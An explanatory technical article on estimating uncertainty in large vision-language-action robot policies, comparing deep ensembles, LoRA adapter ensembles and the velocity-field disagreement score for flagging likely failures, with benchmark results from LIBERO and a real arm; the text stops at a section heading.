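# Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and rephrased instructions as uncertainty estimates for billion-parameter robot policies

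## How a large robot policy produces actions, and what it can be uncertain about

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a large neural network that maps camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state to actions. Engineers usually build one by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it on recorded demonstrations of a robot doing manipulation tasks. Current VLAs have from about half a billion to several billion parameters, and a single policy can perform many tasks.

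A VLA outputs an action for every input, however little the input resembles the demonstrations it was trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed the bottle from a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a bottle of salad dressing. The arm still reached for the usual spot and made the grasping motion in empty air. Uncertainty estimation is meant to give each output a number that rises when the policy is likely to fail, so that the robot can stop, ask a person for help or request more demonstrations.

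The classic approach compares several plausible versions of the model, called members. Disagreement is any measure of how much the members' outputs differ for the same observation. A full ensemble consists of policies with separately trained weights. Members can also be made with fewer resources by adding LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small trainable matrices, to one frozen network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in each run, weight perturbation adds small random changes to a trained model, and a prompt ensemble runs one policy on several rephrasings of the instruction. Others hold that a single run of one policy provides enough information for a useful uncertainty score. The two sides differ over whether a robot can do the extra computation while it moves, and over whether disagreement predicts failure at all.

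### From observation to action chunk

Each cycle of a VLA begins with an observation. For π0, a policy with 3.3 billion parameters (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the observation consists of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. An encoder turns the images into the same kind of vectors that represent words, another layer does the same for the joint angles, and a transformer processes all of these vectors together as one sequence.

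The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. For a single arm, an action typically has seven numbers: three for the change of position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies SmolVLA, a small policy that generates 50 such actions at a time, or 350 numbers per run.

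The robot then executes some or all of the chunk, takes new images and runs the policy again. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which introduced the failure detector FIPER, describes the general cycle, in which the policy predicts H actions, the robot executes the first h of them, and planning starts again. Often h equals H. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, execute full chunks of 8 actions in simulation and of 25 on a real two-armed robot that takes 25 commands a second. The time between commands on that robot, called the control period, is 40 ms, so it moves for a full second on one set of images. A score computed from the policy's output therefore gets one new value per chunk.

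### Tokens, regression and flow matching

VLAs turn the transformer's internal state into numbers in different ways, and the choice determines whether the policy supplies probabilities.

A policy with discrete action tokens generates movements the way a language model generates text. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a policy with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. Each action dimension is divided into 256 equal-width bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, and these bins replace the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary. The policy outputs seven tokens per action, one after another, and is trained with the same cross-entropy loss used for text. For each token, the network computes a probability for every bin. The entropy of these probabilities ranges from 0 bits, when one bin has all the probability, to 8 bits, when all 256 bins are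 equally likely. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its seven chosen tokens.

Policies with newer tokenizers still produce token probabilities, but these are less directly tied to the movement. *SCALE* (2026) describes how π0-FAST uses a cosine transform and a text-compression scheme to convert a whole chunk of actions into a token sequence of variable length. Because a token no longer represents one direction of movement at one moment, high entropy at that token is harder to interpret.

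A policy can also produce actions by regression, without tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced the output layer of OpenVLA with a small network that maps the internal state directly to action values, and trained it to minimize the average absolute difference from the demonstrated actions. The resulting policy, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs no probabilities and returns the same chunk each time it receives the same observation, so there is no distribution to sample from. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, every steering value between the two has the same expected absolute error, so the loss does not penalize driving into the obstacle. This theoretical weakness did not visibly reduce performance on the LIBERO benchmark, where the regression version succeeded in 95.3% of runs, compared with 95.4% for a version trained with diffusion, a close relative of flow matching.

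Flow matching generates a chunk by moving random noise step by step along a learned velocity field. In training, the network receives the observation and a point on the straight line between random noise ε and a demonstrated chunk A, given by sA + (1 − s)ε for some s between 0 and 1. It learns to predict the velocity A − ε. At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise at s = 0 and repeatedly adds the predicted velocity times a small step size. Black and colleagues use ten steps of 0.1. In one dimension, with noise at −0.4 and a single possible action at 1, the velocity is 1.4, and ten steps of 0.14 cover the distance. Where the demonstrations split between left and right, some noise samples move to the left and others to the right, so the policy can represent both options without averaging them.

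A flow-matching policy therefore provides samples but doesn't directly give the probability of any of them. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, note that a sample's likelihood can in principle be computed from a larger differential equation, but that this takes a prohibitive amount of computation for outputs with many dimensions. Of the three output types, only discrete tokens come with explicit probabilities, and the field has largely stopped using them for the final action. Some recent policies combine the types. The policy in *π\*0.6* (2025) learns to predict a tokenized version of each chunk during training, while a flow-matching component with 860 million parameters produces the continuous actions for the robot.

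### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Even when a policy outputs probabilities, they may describe the wrong kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the data itself, such as two equally good ways to grasp a cup. More demonstrations would not remove it, because people would still use both grasps. Keller and colleagues also count chance in physical contact as aleatoric, since the same push can send an object to different places. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more relevant training data would reduce it. For example, if no demonstration contains a cup without a handle, several policies can fit the demonstrations equally well and still treat such a cup differently. A few demonstrations with such cups might show which policy is right.

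The formal definitions treat the network's weights θ as unknown. Given the training data D, some weights are more plausible than others, and the posterior distribution p(θ | D) expresses how plausible each is. For an observation x and an action a, Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, split the variance of the prediction into two parts:

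Var(a | x, D) = E_θ[ Var(a | x, θ) ] + Var_θ( E[a | x, θ] )

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread of actions under fixed weights, averaged over plausible weights. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the spread of the models' mean actions. Nobody can compute the posterior over weights exactly for a network this large, so in practice a few ensemble members approximate it.

Entropy gives a second version of the same split. Römer and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the action and the weights:

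I(a; θ | x, D) = H[ p(a | x, D) ] − E_θ[ H[ p(a | x, θ) ] ]

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average of the members' predicted distributions. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and subtracting it from the total gives the epistemic part.

The table illustrates the formula with several cases for a policy that has one action dimension, two members and two possible actions, left and right. Entropies are in bits.

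| Case | Member 1 (left / right) | Member 2 (left / right) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| D | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In case A, both members have learned that either direction will do. The averaged prediction is half left and half right, with an entropy of one bit. Each member's own prediction has the same entropy, so the difference is zero. In case B, the averaged prediction is the same, but each member's own prediction has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. The variance formula gives the same split. With left as −1 and right as +1, the total variance is 1 in both cases, all of it within the members in case A and between them in case B.

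Now suppose the robot carries only member 1 and samples it a thousand times. In case A it gets about 500 lefts and 500 rights, a large spread even though epistemic uncertainty is zero. In case B it gets a thousand lefts, with no spread, even though epistemic uncertainty is at its largest. It also gets a thousand lefts in case D, where the members agree. It would not help if the single model had learned the averaged prediction, because its samples would then be half left and half right in both A and B. Telling the cases apart requires a record of which member produced which action, and one set of weights cannot provide it.

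In flow-matching policies, drawing new starting noise for the same network shows mainly the aleatoric spread, so Lee and Har give every ensemble member the same noise and attribute the remaining differences to the weights. Römer and colleagues compare the ensemble members' velocities while generating an action, and call the resulting score velocity-field disagreement.

The example shows what a single model's entropy means, but not how useful it is. Keller and colleagues accept that entropy scores can correlate with how well the demonstrations cover a situation, through side effects of training, although by design they cannot represent uncertainty about the function the model has learned. A score might therefore predict failures well even if it doesn't measure what its name suggests.

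Case D shows that the epistemic score can also miss a failure. If the correct direction is to the right, both members are wrong and the robot will fail, but the score is zero. Members trained on the same demonstrations can easily share a mistake. The score is also limited by the number of members. With M members, it can be at most log₂ M bits, which is one bit for two members and two bits for four.

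Entropy and variance can rank situations differently. A policy that splits its probability evenly between two neighbouring bins has an entropy of one bit, the same as a policy split between far left and far right, even though neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement. Variance accounts for distance, but it is also large when a policy has learned two good routes around an obstacle, which does not indicate real confusion. Römer and colleagues prefer entropy in FIPER for this reason. Two equally likely actions at −1 and +1 have a variance of 1 and an entropy of one bit, while probability spread evenly from about −1.73 to +1.73 has the same variance but an entropy of four bits over 16 equal bins.

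### From a score to an alarm

Whether a disagreement score of 0.02 is high depends on the policy, the robot and the method, so an alarm needs a threshold fitted to data. Several groups set this threshold using only successful runs, because failures are dangerous and expensive to collect on real hardware.

Lee and Har first average the score over the last five action chunks, so that a single odd chunk does not set off the alarm. They then record the highest average in each successful calibration run. The maximum matters because the robot checks the score many times per run. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, only about a fifth of 30-chunk runs would finish without a false alarm.

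The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. With N calibration runs and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the recorded maxima, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 50 runs and an error rate of 5%, 51 × 0.95 is 48.45, so k is 49 and the threshold is the second largest of the 50 maxima. If a new successful run is like the calibration runs, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%. The lowest error rate available with N runs is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% rate requires at least 19 runs, and with ten runs the lowest rate is 1/11, about 9%.

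A threshold can also change during a run. Römer and colleagues found that scores vary considerably during a run and are often lowest at the start, and they fit a time-varying threshold for FIPER. Lee and Har keep theirs constant because a policy in an unfamiliar scene may work faster or slower than in the calibration runs, so the same time step may fall at a different stage of the task.

The guarantee limits false alarms only on successful runs like those used for calibration. It does not ensure that the detector catches any failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Under distribution shift, when the situations met in use differ from those in the training data, even the limit on false alarms no longer holds, and only tests can show how the detector behaves.

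### Measures and benchmarks

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The measure requires no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores.

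Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that trigger the alarm and the share of successes that don't. If a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, an alarm that never sounds is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor balanced accuracy if its threshold was fitted in familiar scenes and is too high or too low for new ones.

Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence a method outputs and the observed success rate, so it applies only to methods that output a confidence. A policy that reports 80% confidence but succeeds in 60% of those runs is off by 20 percentage points. Römer and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean the rank correlation between a policy's average uncertainty on each task and its success rate on that task, which does not require a confidence output.

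Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks for a single robot arm. Kim and colleagues describe the four suites in common use, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also known as LIBERO-10), each with ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. Their OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of runs on average. At that rate, 500 runs would include about 15 failures, which is very few for testing a failure detector.

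High scores on LIBERO are also weak evidence of competence. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test tasks are the training tasks with slight changes in the starting positions of objects. Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, alters the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of instructions, the task itself or the surroundings. In some of these settings, success rates fell from above 90% to zero. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before. The size of the drop depends on what is changed. For π0.5, a successor of π0, Lee and Har measured success rates between 11% and 44% after changes of position, but between 67% and 98% after changes to the look of objects. A test of uncertainty scores needs this mixture of successes and failures. Sample sizes differ between studies. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows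 a protocol with 200 runs for each combination of suite and change, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of 3.5 points.

The LIBERO-Plus benchmark (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven factors, including the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the lighting and the instruction. Moving the camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and changing the starting pose cut it to 6.6%. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. Policies have since become much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for its own model, 2.1 points higher than for π0.5.

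Uncertainty researchers still use standard LIBERO by training a policy on some tasks, leaving others poorly covered, and checking whether the uncertainty score is higher on the poorly covered ones. Keller and colleagues found that on LIBERO-10 this set-up mainly measures how well a score separates tasks the demonstrations cover from those they don't. Within one task, chance variation between runs hides much of the difference between easy and hard starting positions, so a good result in this set-up is only weak evidence that the score can predict which runs will fail.

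## The case for training several policies

The most direct way to get several plausible models is to train a network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods, which approximate the posterior over weights. Engineers already combined networks to make predictions more accurate, but the three researchers knew of no earlier study of whether such ensembles also give good uncertainty estimates.

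*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), which deals with industrial image classification, describes the usual way to build an ensemble. Each member trains independently on the whole dataset, with its own random starting weights and order of examples. At test time, the prediction is the average of the members' outputs. Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of members. In the original experiments, five members gave a clear improvement over one network, and going beyond ten added little.

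### Why separately trained networks disagree

Training moves every member's output towards the demonstrated action on the observations in the demonstrations. The loss doesn't directly constrain outputs on other observations, so those depend on the member's random initialization and the order of its training examples. Suppose an observation is a single number x, and the demonstrations show the action 0 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = 1. One member might learn a = x and another a = x + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1), both of which match the demonstrations exactly. Their actions differ by about 0.05 at x = 0.75, between two demonstrations, and by 3 at x = 2, outside their range.

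Keller and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and that their disagreement can track noise in the data more closely than the amount of data. They regard disagreement as an indirect signal of how well the demonstrations cover a situation. An ensemble whose uncertainty estimates are too low everywhere can still be useful if it ranks situations correctly, since a ranking may be enough to decide where the robot should ask for help.

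Researchers have long studied when a robot should ask for help in imitation learning, where it learns from a person's demonstrations. In interactive imitation learning, an expert also gives feedback on situations the robot gets into by itself, and some methods estimate uncertainty or risk to decide when to call on the expert. One such estimate is the disagreement among the networks in an ensemble. The networks in that early work were small enough to train several times.

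### Fine-tuning one checkpoint several times

Training every ensemble member from scratch is too expensive for VLAs. Römer and colleagues call the cost of pretraining several generalist policies prohibitive. Each additional member would need its own training run on the whole pretraining dataset.

Their solution is to fine-tune one pretrained checkpoint several times on a smaller dataset, reshuffled for each ensemble member. In the LIBERO experiments, this dataset has 1,437 demonstrations, and each member trains for 30,000 steps. Later updates of 4,000 steps take about 30 minutes for SmolVLA on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, the initial fine-tuning would take roughly four hours. Most of the experiments use two members, one to control the robot and one for comparison.

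A second ensemble member still means that every later update of the policy has to be done twice. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) put the size of a second SmolVLA at 1.2 GB, and they consider independent copies resource-intensive at the scale of foundation policies.

### Bounding epistemic uncertainty by pairwise divergence

The mutual information between action and weights is hard to compute for a flow-matching policy, which provides only samples. Römer and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is the average, over samples from p, of the logarithm of p divided by q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as q assigns less probability to what p produces. The bound is

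I(a; θ | x, D) ≤ E_θ,θ′[ KL( p(a | x, θ) ‖ p(a | x, θ′) ) ]

where θ and θ′ are two independent draws from the plausible weights. It follows from two facts. The mutual information equals the average divergence of each member's distribution from the members' averaged distribution. And because KL divergence is convex, the divergence from an average is never larger than the average of the divergences.

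The two-member cases from the previous section show how loose the bound can be. When the members agree, as in cases A and D, the mutual information and the bound are both zero. In case C, where one member goes left with 90% probability and the other goes right with 90% probability, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the bound is 1.27 bits. In case B, where one member always goes left and the other always goes right, the mutual information is one bit but the bound is infinite, because each member gives zero probability to the other's action. The bound ranks the cases in the same order as mutual information but exaggerates the differences between them. It also has no upper limit, while mutual information can't exceed one bit for two members.

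### The velocity-field theorem

The KL divergence still involves probabilities. The central result of Römer and colleagues removes them by expressing the divergence through velocities, which a flow-matching policy computes anyway. Let v₁ and v₂ be the velocity fields of two members for the same observation, and let z be a partly generated chunk at flow time s, where s = 0 is pure noise and s = 1 is the finished chunk. Then

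KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E[ ‖v₁(z, s) − v₂(z, s)‖² ] ds

where the expectation runs over the chunks that member 1 passes through at time s.

The proof begins with the observation that both members start from the same Gaussian noise. Their divergence at s = 0 is therefore zero, and the divergence between the finished chunks is the integral of its rate of change. A velocity field moves probability around without creating or destroying any. Using this and integration by parts, the rate of change becomes

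E[ (v₁ − v₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ now stand for the distributions of the partly generated chunks at time s, and ∇log p is the direction in which a distribution's log-probability rises fastest.

The remaining step is to get rid of these gradients. Training on straight lines between noise and data ties the gradient to the velocity. From a partly generated chunk z, the expected finished chunk is z + (1 − s)v. Tweedie's formula, a standard result about Gaussian noise, links that expectation to the gradient:

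∇log p = (s·v − z) / (1 − s)

Subtracting member 2's version of this expression from member 1's cancels z and leaves s/(1 − s) times (v₁ − v₂). Substituting that into the rate of change gives the weighted squared velocity difference.

To illustrate the theorem in one dimension, suppose member 1's actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and member 2's follow one with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between them is exactly 0.5 nats. The two velocities differ by (1 − s)/(s² + (1 − s)²) at every z. Squaring this difference, multiplying by s/(1 − s) and summing over ten steps of 0.1 gives 0.498.

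If both standard deviations shrink to 0.1, the same gap between the means gives a divergence of 50. The score therefore measures the gap between members relative to their standard deviations. The ten-step sum is less accurate here, at about 39, and 71% of it comes from the last step.

The theorem requires smooth velocity fields and distributions whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The gradient formula also assumes that each field is the exact average velocity for some distribution of finished chunks. A trained network only approximates such a field, and the approximation may be poor for unfamiliar observations, where the score matters most. The score is therefore an estimate motivated by the theorem, and whether it works has to be tested experimentally.

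### The two-member algorithm

The resulting score is velocity-field disagreement (VFD). For two members and ten integration steps, the computation runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of noise chunks for each member.
2. At the current flow time s, starting from 0, evaluate both members' velocities at every partly generated chunk, regardless of which member is generating it.
3. For each member's batch, average the squared distance between the two velocities, multiply it by s/(1 − s) and by 1/20, and add the result to the score.
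4. Move each chunk forward by 0.1 times the velocity of the member generating it. Repeat from step 2 until s reaches 1.

The factor 1/20 is the step size of 0.1 times the 1/2 from averaging over the two members. Member 1's chunks estimate the divergence of member 2 from member 1, and member 2's chunks estimate the reverse. The weight is zero at the first step, where the chunks are pure noise, and 9 at the last, s = 0.9. It would be infinite at s = 1, which the sum does not include.

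Comparing both velocities at the same point keeps aleatoric variation out of the score. Two members that agree, as in case A, score zero even though their finished chunks vary widely.

### Does the score track task difficulty?

Römer and colleagues tested VFD on three large policies: SmolVLA (550 million parameters), X-VLA (900 million) and FastWAM (6 billion). FastWAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict video as well as actions. The researchers used two-member ensembles and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

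The group trained the ensemble members on 30 tasks from three LIBERO suites and on three of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long. Policies trained without those three never succeeded on the long tasks. The group then fine-tuned each ensemble for 15 rounds, adding five randomly chosen demonstrations per round. In every round, they averaged the uncertainty at each task's starting observations and compared it with the success rate on that task, which they measured by running the first member. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, averaged over rounds, with the sign reversed so that a value of 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises.

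| Policy | VFD | GU | Action-L2 | ACE | DECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.29 | 0.03 |

Three of the rival scores also compare ensemble members. Action-L2 is the average distance between finished chunks that start from independent noise. It includes aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if two members agree perfectly that −1 and +1 are equally good actions, half of the pairs lie 2 apart, so the score is 1.

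Generative Uncertainty (GU) avoids this by giving all members the same noise. It computes the variance across members for each number in the finished chunk, then adds up the logarithms of these variances. GU came second to VFD on all three policies, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from controlling the noise.

DECU compares velocities at one late flow time, 0.995, and converts the squared distances into an approximation of mutual information. With two ensemble members, this approximation cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693. A squared distance of 5 gives 0.686, so larger disagreements barely increase it. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that DECU saturated in a similar way in tests with π0.5, and saturation may explain its weak results here too.

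ACE needs only one policy and measures the entropy of its sampled positions. Two other scores, which use the token probabilities of SmolVLA's language model, reached only 0.10 and −0.04.

VFD had the highest correlation on every policy, but its lead over GU on X-VLA is small, at 0.53 (standard deviation 0.02 across seeds) against 0.48 (0.06). The FastWAM result varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Each correlation is computed from only ten tasks, so a single one has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging over 15 rounds gives limited help because all rounds share the same tasks and most of the training data. The evidence is strongest for the smallest policy, and only FastWAM has more than a billion parameters.

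A good ranking of tasks helps in choosing which demonstrations to collect. SAVE, the group's method for this, picks uncertain tasks more often and then requests a demonstration from the most uncertain starting position within the chosen task. SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long averaged 66.1% success over the last three rounds when SAVE used VFD, 61.0% when it used GU, and 52.6% with random selection. Choosing tasks by uncertainty contributed 11.1 percentage points, while choosing starting positions contributed 3.4. VFD was therefore more useful for finding poorly covered tasks than for distinguishing situations within a task.

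On a real robot arm, the average success rate after 150 new demonstrations was 47% with VFD and 39% with random selection, the best alternative. Each evaluation had only 30 runs, so the size of this gain is uncertain. The formal significance test was on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. SAVE did better with VFD than with GU in nine of ten paired runs on this task.

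### Detecting failures during a run

Römer and colleagues use a simpler version of the score for the alarm, which has to run on every new chunk. They compare velocities at only four flow times, and only along the chunks that the acting policy generates. They set the threshold using successful runs, 20 per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot.

The tests covered three environments. On Push-T, a small policy ran under familiar conditions. On LIBERO-Plus, the group tested SmolVLA on six of the benchmark's seven kinds of change, leaving out changed instructions because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs. On the real arm, SmolVLA placed a bowl on a plate, stacked a bowl on others and put a Lego brick into a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background. The failure tests did not include X-VLA or FastWAM.

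| Environment | Test runs | VFD balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 200 | 0.64 | 38% | 89% | 0.55 (STAC, ACE) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 1,800 | 0.79 | 92% | 66% | 0.75 (ACE) |
| Real robot | 152 | 0.73 | 60% | 87% | 0.70 (logpZO) |

VFD's balanced accuracy averaged 0.72 across the three environments, eight points above logpZO, the next-best method overall. Its lead over the best other method in each environment was smaller on average, at nine points on Push-T, four on LIBERO-Plus and three on the real robot. VFD came first in all three environments, while every other method did poorly in at least one.

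The competing methods logpZO and RND-OE are novelty detectors, which learn what the training observations look like and react to anything unusual. On LIBERO-Plus they caught 99% of failures but raised false alarms in almost two thirds of successful runs. Across the three environments, VFD raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. An unfamiliar bowl of fruit in the background makes an observation unusual, but it doesn't necessarily change what either ensemble member would do.

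ACE and STAC use the acting policy's own samples, which can agree with each other and still be wrong. STAC checks whether successive chunks are consistent. Both methods rarely flagged successful runs, but they missed most failures on the real robot, where ACE caught 22% and STAC 4%.

VFD's alarms tend to come late. On the real robot they came on average about halfway through the maximum run length, while logpZO's came after 14%. logpZO also scored higher there, 0.64 against 0.58, on a variant of balanced accuracy that gives more credit for early alarms. Results varied between tasks too. VFD reached 0.81 for stacking bowls but only 0.60 for the drawer task, where it caught 30% of failures and logpZO scored 0.71. If a late alarm means a broken object, a robot's operator might prefer logpZO despite its false alarms.

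Outside tests of two-member ensembles have given mixed results. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues trained small flow-matching policies on three simulated robomimic tasks and shifted the starting positions of the arm and the objects. Scores from two separately trained policies detected failures better than any of their single-policy scores. But when they used uncertainty to select demonstrations for fine-tuning SmolVLA, their own single-policy score raised success by 3.5 points over random selection, more than two-member VFD did. Keller and colleagues also report single-policy scores that compete with a two-policy ensemble.

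### Are members from one checkpoint too alike?

Ensemble members usually differ because they start from different random weights and see the training data in a different order. When they are fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint, they no longer start from different random weights, so they differ mainly in the order of the fine-tuning data. They may also share mistakes inherited from pretraining, which disagreement between them cannot reveal.

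Römer and colleagues found that ensembles of two, three and four SmolVLA members ranked tasks about equally well on LIBERO-Long, and they take this as a sign that the members have not collapsed into one solution. The inference is weak, because adding a third near-copy to two near-copies would also change little. The correlation of 0.71 is better evidence, because it means that the differences between members, however small, are larger on tasks where the policy fails more often. For failure detection on the real robot, however, four members did better than two, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 instead of 0.73, so a single comparison policy misses some of the available signal.

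The group also compared a fine-tuned second member with one drawn from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights and samples new weights from it, here only for the policy's last layer. Fitting the approximation took about five hours per checkpoint, compared with 30 minutes to update a second member. Over the first five rounds, VFD tracked task success much better with the fine-tuned member, so the reshuffled members differ in more useful ways than random draws of the last layer do. Those draws are a weak baseline, however, because a last layer can only reflect information that the earlier layers have kept, as Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues point out. They obtained better scores by also giving the last layer the policy's image and language features.

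None of these experiments measures how much an ensemble loses when its policies start from the same checkpoint. Measuring that would require pretraining several VLAs separately, which the method is meant to avoid. Until someone makes the comparison, a high VFD score is more informative than a low one, because disagreement shows that the demonstrations left room for different behaviour, while agreement may come from the shared checkpoint.

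### Would one larger model do as well?

Abe and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network can match the gains of deep ensembles in uncertainty estimation and robustness. If the same holds for robot policies, the memory for a second SmolVLA would be better used for one policy of about 1.1 billion parameters, which might also fail less often.

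The result does not apply directly to flow-matching policies. A larger classifier still outputs a probability for each class, which can serve as its uncertainty score, but a larger flow-matching policy still outputs only samples. VFD cannot score a single network of any size because it uses only the differences between ensemble members.

The only relevant evidence comes from FastWAM, which has about eleven times as many parameters as SmolVLA. The correlation between task success and the spread of the policy's own samples, measured by ACE, was reversed (−0.29), with samples more spread out on tasks where the policy did better. Comparing two FastWAM members with VFD gave a correlation of 0.44, in the expected direction. These results come from a single policy, which differs from SmolVLA in much more than size. Römer and colleagues did not test a two-member ensemble against one policy with the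 same total number of parameters, so the objection remains open for VLAs.

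## The case for several small adapters on one shared backbone

A full ensemble stores and trains every weight of every member, even when all the members start as copies of one checkpoint. With adapters, the members share one frozen copy of the policy, called the backbone, and each member trains only a small set of added weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which engineers use to fine-tune large language models on modest hardware.

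Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, built ensembles from small adapters on one shared backbone because few settings have enough memory for five large language models. A robot that runs its policy on a single graphics card has the same problem.

### The size of an adapter

Each layer of a transformer multiplies its inputs by weight matrices. With LoRA, member k replaces a weight matrix W with

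W_k = W + B_k A_k

where W is the same for all members. Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns and the rank, which sets the size of the adapter, is 32. A_k then has 32 rows and 4096 columns, and B_k has 4096 rows and 32 columns. A_k condenses the layer's 4096 inputs into 32 numbers, and B_k turns those 32 numbers into a correction for each of the 4096 outputs.

The two small matrices have 2 × 32 × 4096 = 262,144 parameters, 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. At the same ratio, an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter policy such as OpenVLA has about 110 million parameters. At two bytes per weight, five full copies of the policy occupy 70 GB, while one copy with five adapters occupies about 15 GB, including 1.1 GB for the adapters.

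The savings in training memory are larger. Adam, a common optimizer, needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes each, these take 84 GB for 7 billion weights but 1.3 GB for an adapter.

Adapters reduce training time much less. Each training step still runs the whole network forwards and passes the error signal back through the adapted layers. The step mainly saves time by not computing gradients for the frozen weights, which takes roughly a third of the arithmetic when every weight is trainable. Keller and colleagues needed 34.8 minutes of GPU time to update the second SmolVLA in an ensemble after each round of new demonstrations. If that update trains all the weights, adapters would shorten it to about 23 minutes at best.

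### Why every member still needs its own pass

Adapters save memory, but they don't reduce the arithmetic at run time. The members receive the same images and instruction, so their activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, are identical up to the first adapted layer. After that layer they differ, so each member needs its own pass through the rest of the network. If the adapters start in the first layer, five members need five complete passes. The small matrices add about 1.6% to each pass, so the total arithmetic is slightly more than for five separate policies.

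A graphics card can run these passes together as one batch. For each layer it computes

y_k = W x_k + B_k (A_k x_k)

where x_k is member k's input and y_k its output. The first term uses the same matrix for every member, so the card can stack the five inputs and multiply them all by W in one operation. It then applies each member's small matrices to that member's input. Batching means that the card reads W from memory once instead of five times. This helps most when reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, as it often does when a policy generates one action token at a time. It helps less with camera images, because an image can supply hundreds of tokens, enough to keep the processor busy for a single member.

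Batching also requires the adapters to stay separate from W. When there is only one adapter, engineers often add the product BA to W in advance to avoid the extra computation, but doing this with several adapters would again produce a full-sized matrix for each.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a batched LoRA ensemble for a language model that writes code. The adapters take turns generating programs, and all of them score every program in a single forward pass, processed in pieces. For each token, the system computes the mutual information between the token and the choice of adapter. The same calculation could work for a policy with discrete action tokens, but flow-matching policies would need a score such as VFD instead.

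Most tokens in a program are routine ones, such as brackets and indentation, and the adapters agree on them. Scoring each token separately keeps this agreement from hiding a disagreement elsewhere. Averaging over an action chunk can hide disagreement in the same way. If two members give opposite gripper commands, −1 and +1, in five of SmolVLA's 50 actions and agree on everything else, the variance averaged over all 350 numbers is 0.014. Two members that differ by 0.24 in every number get the same average, although the gripper conflict may matter far more for the task.

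### Several action heads on one vision-language model

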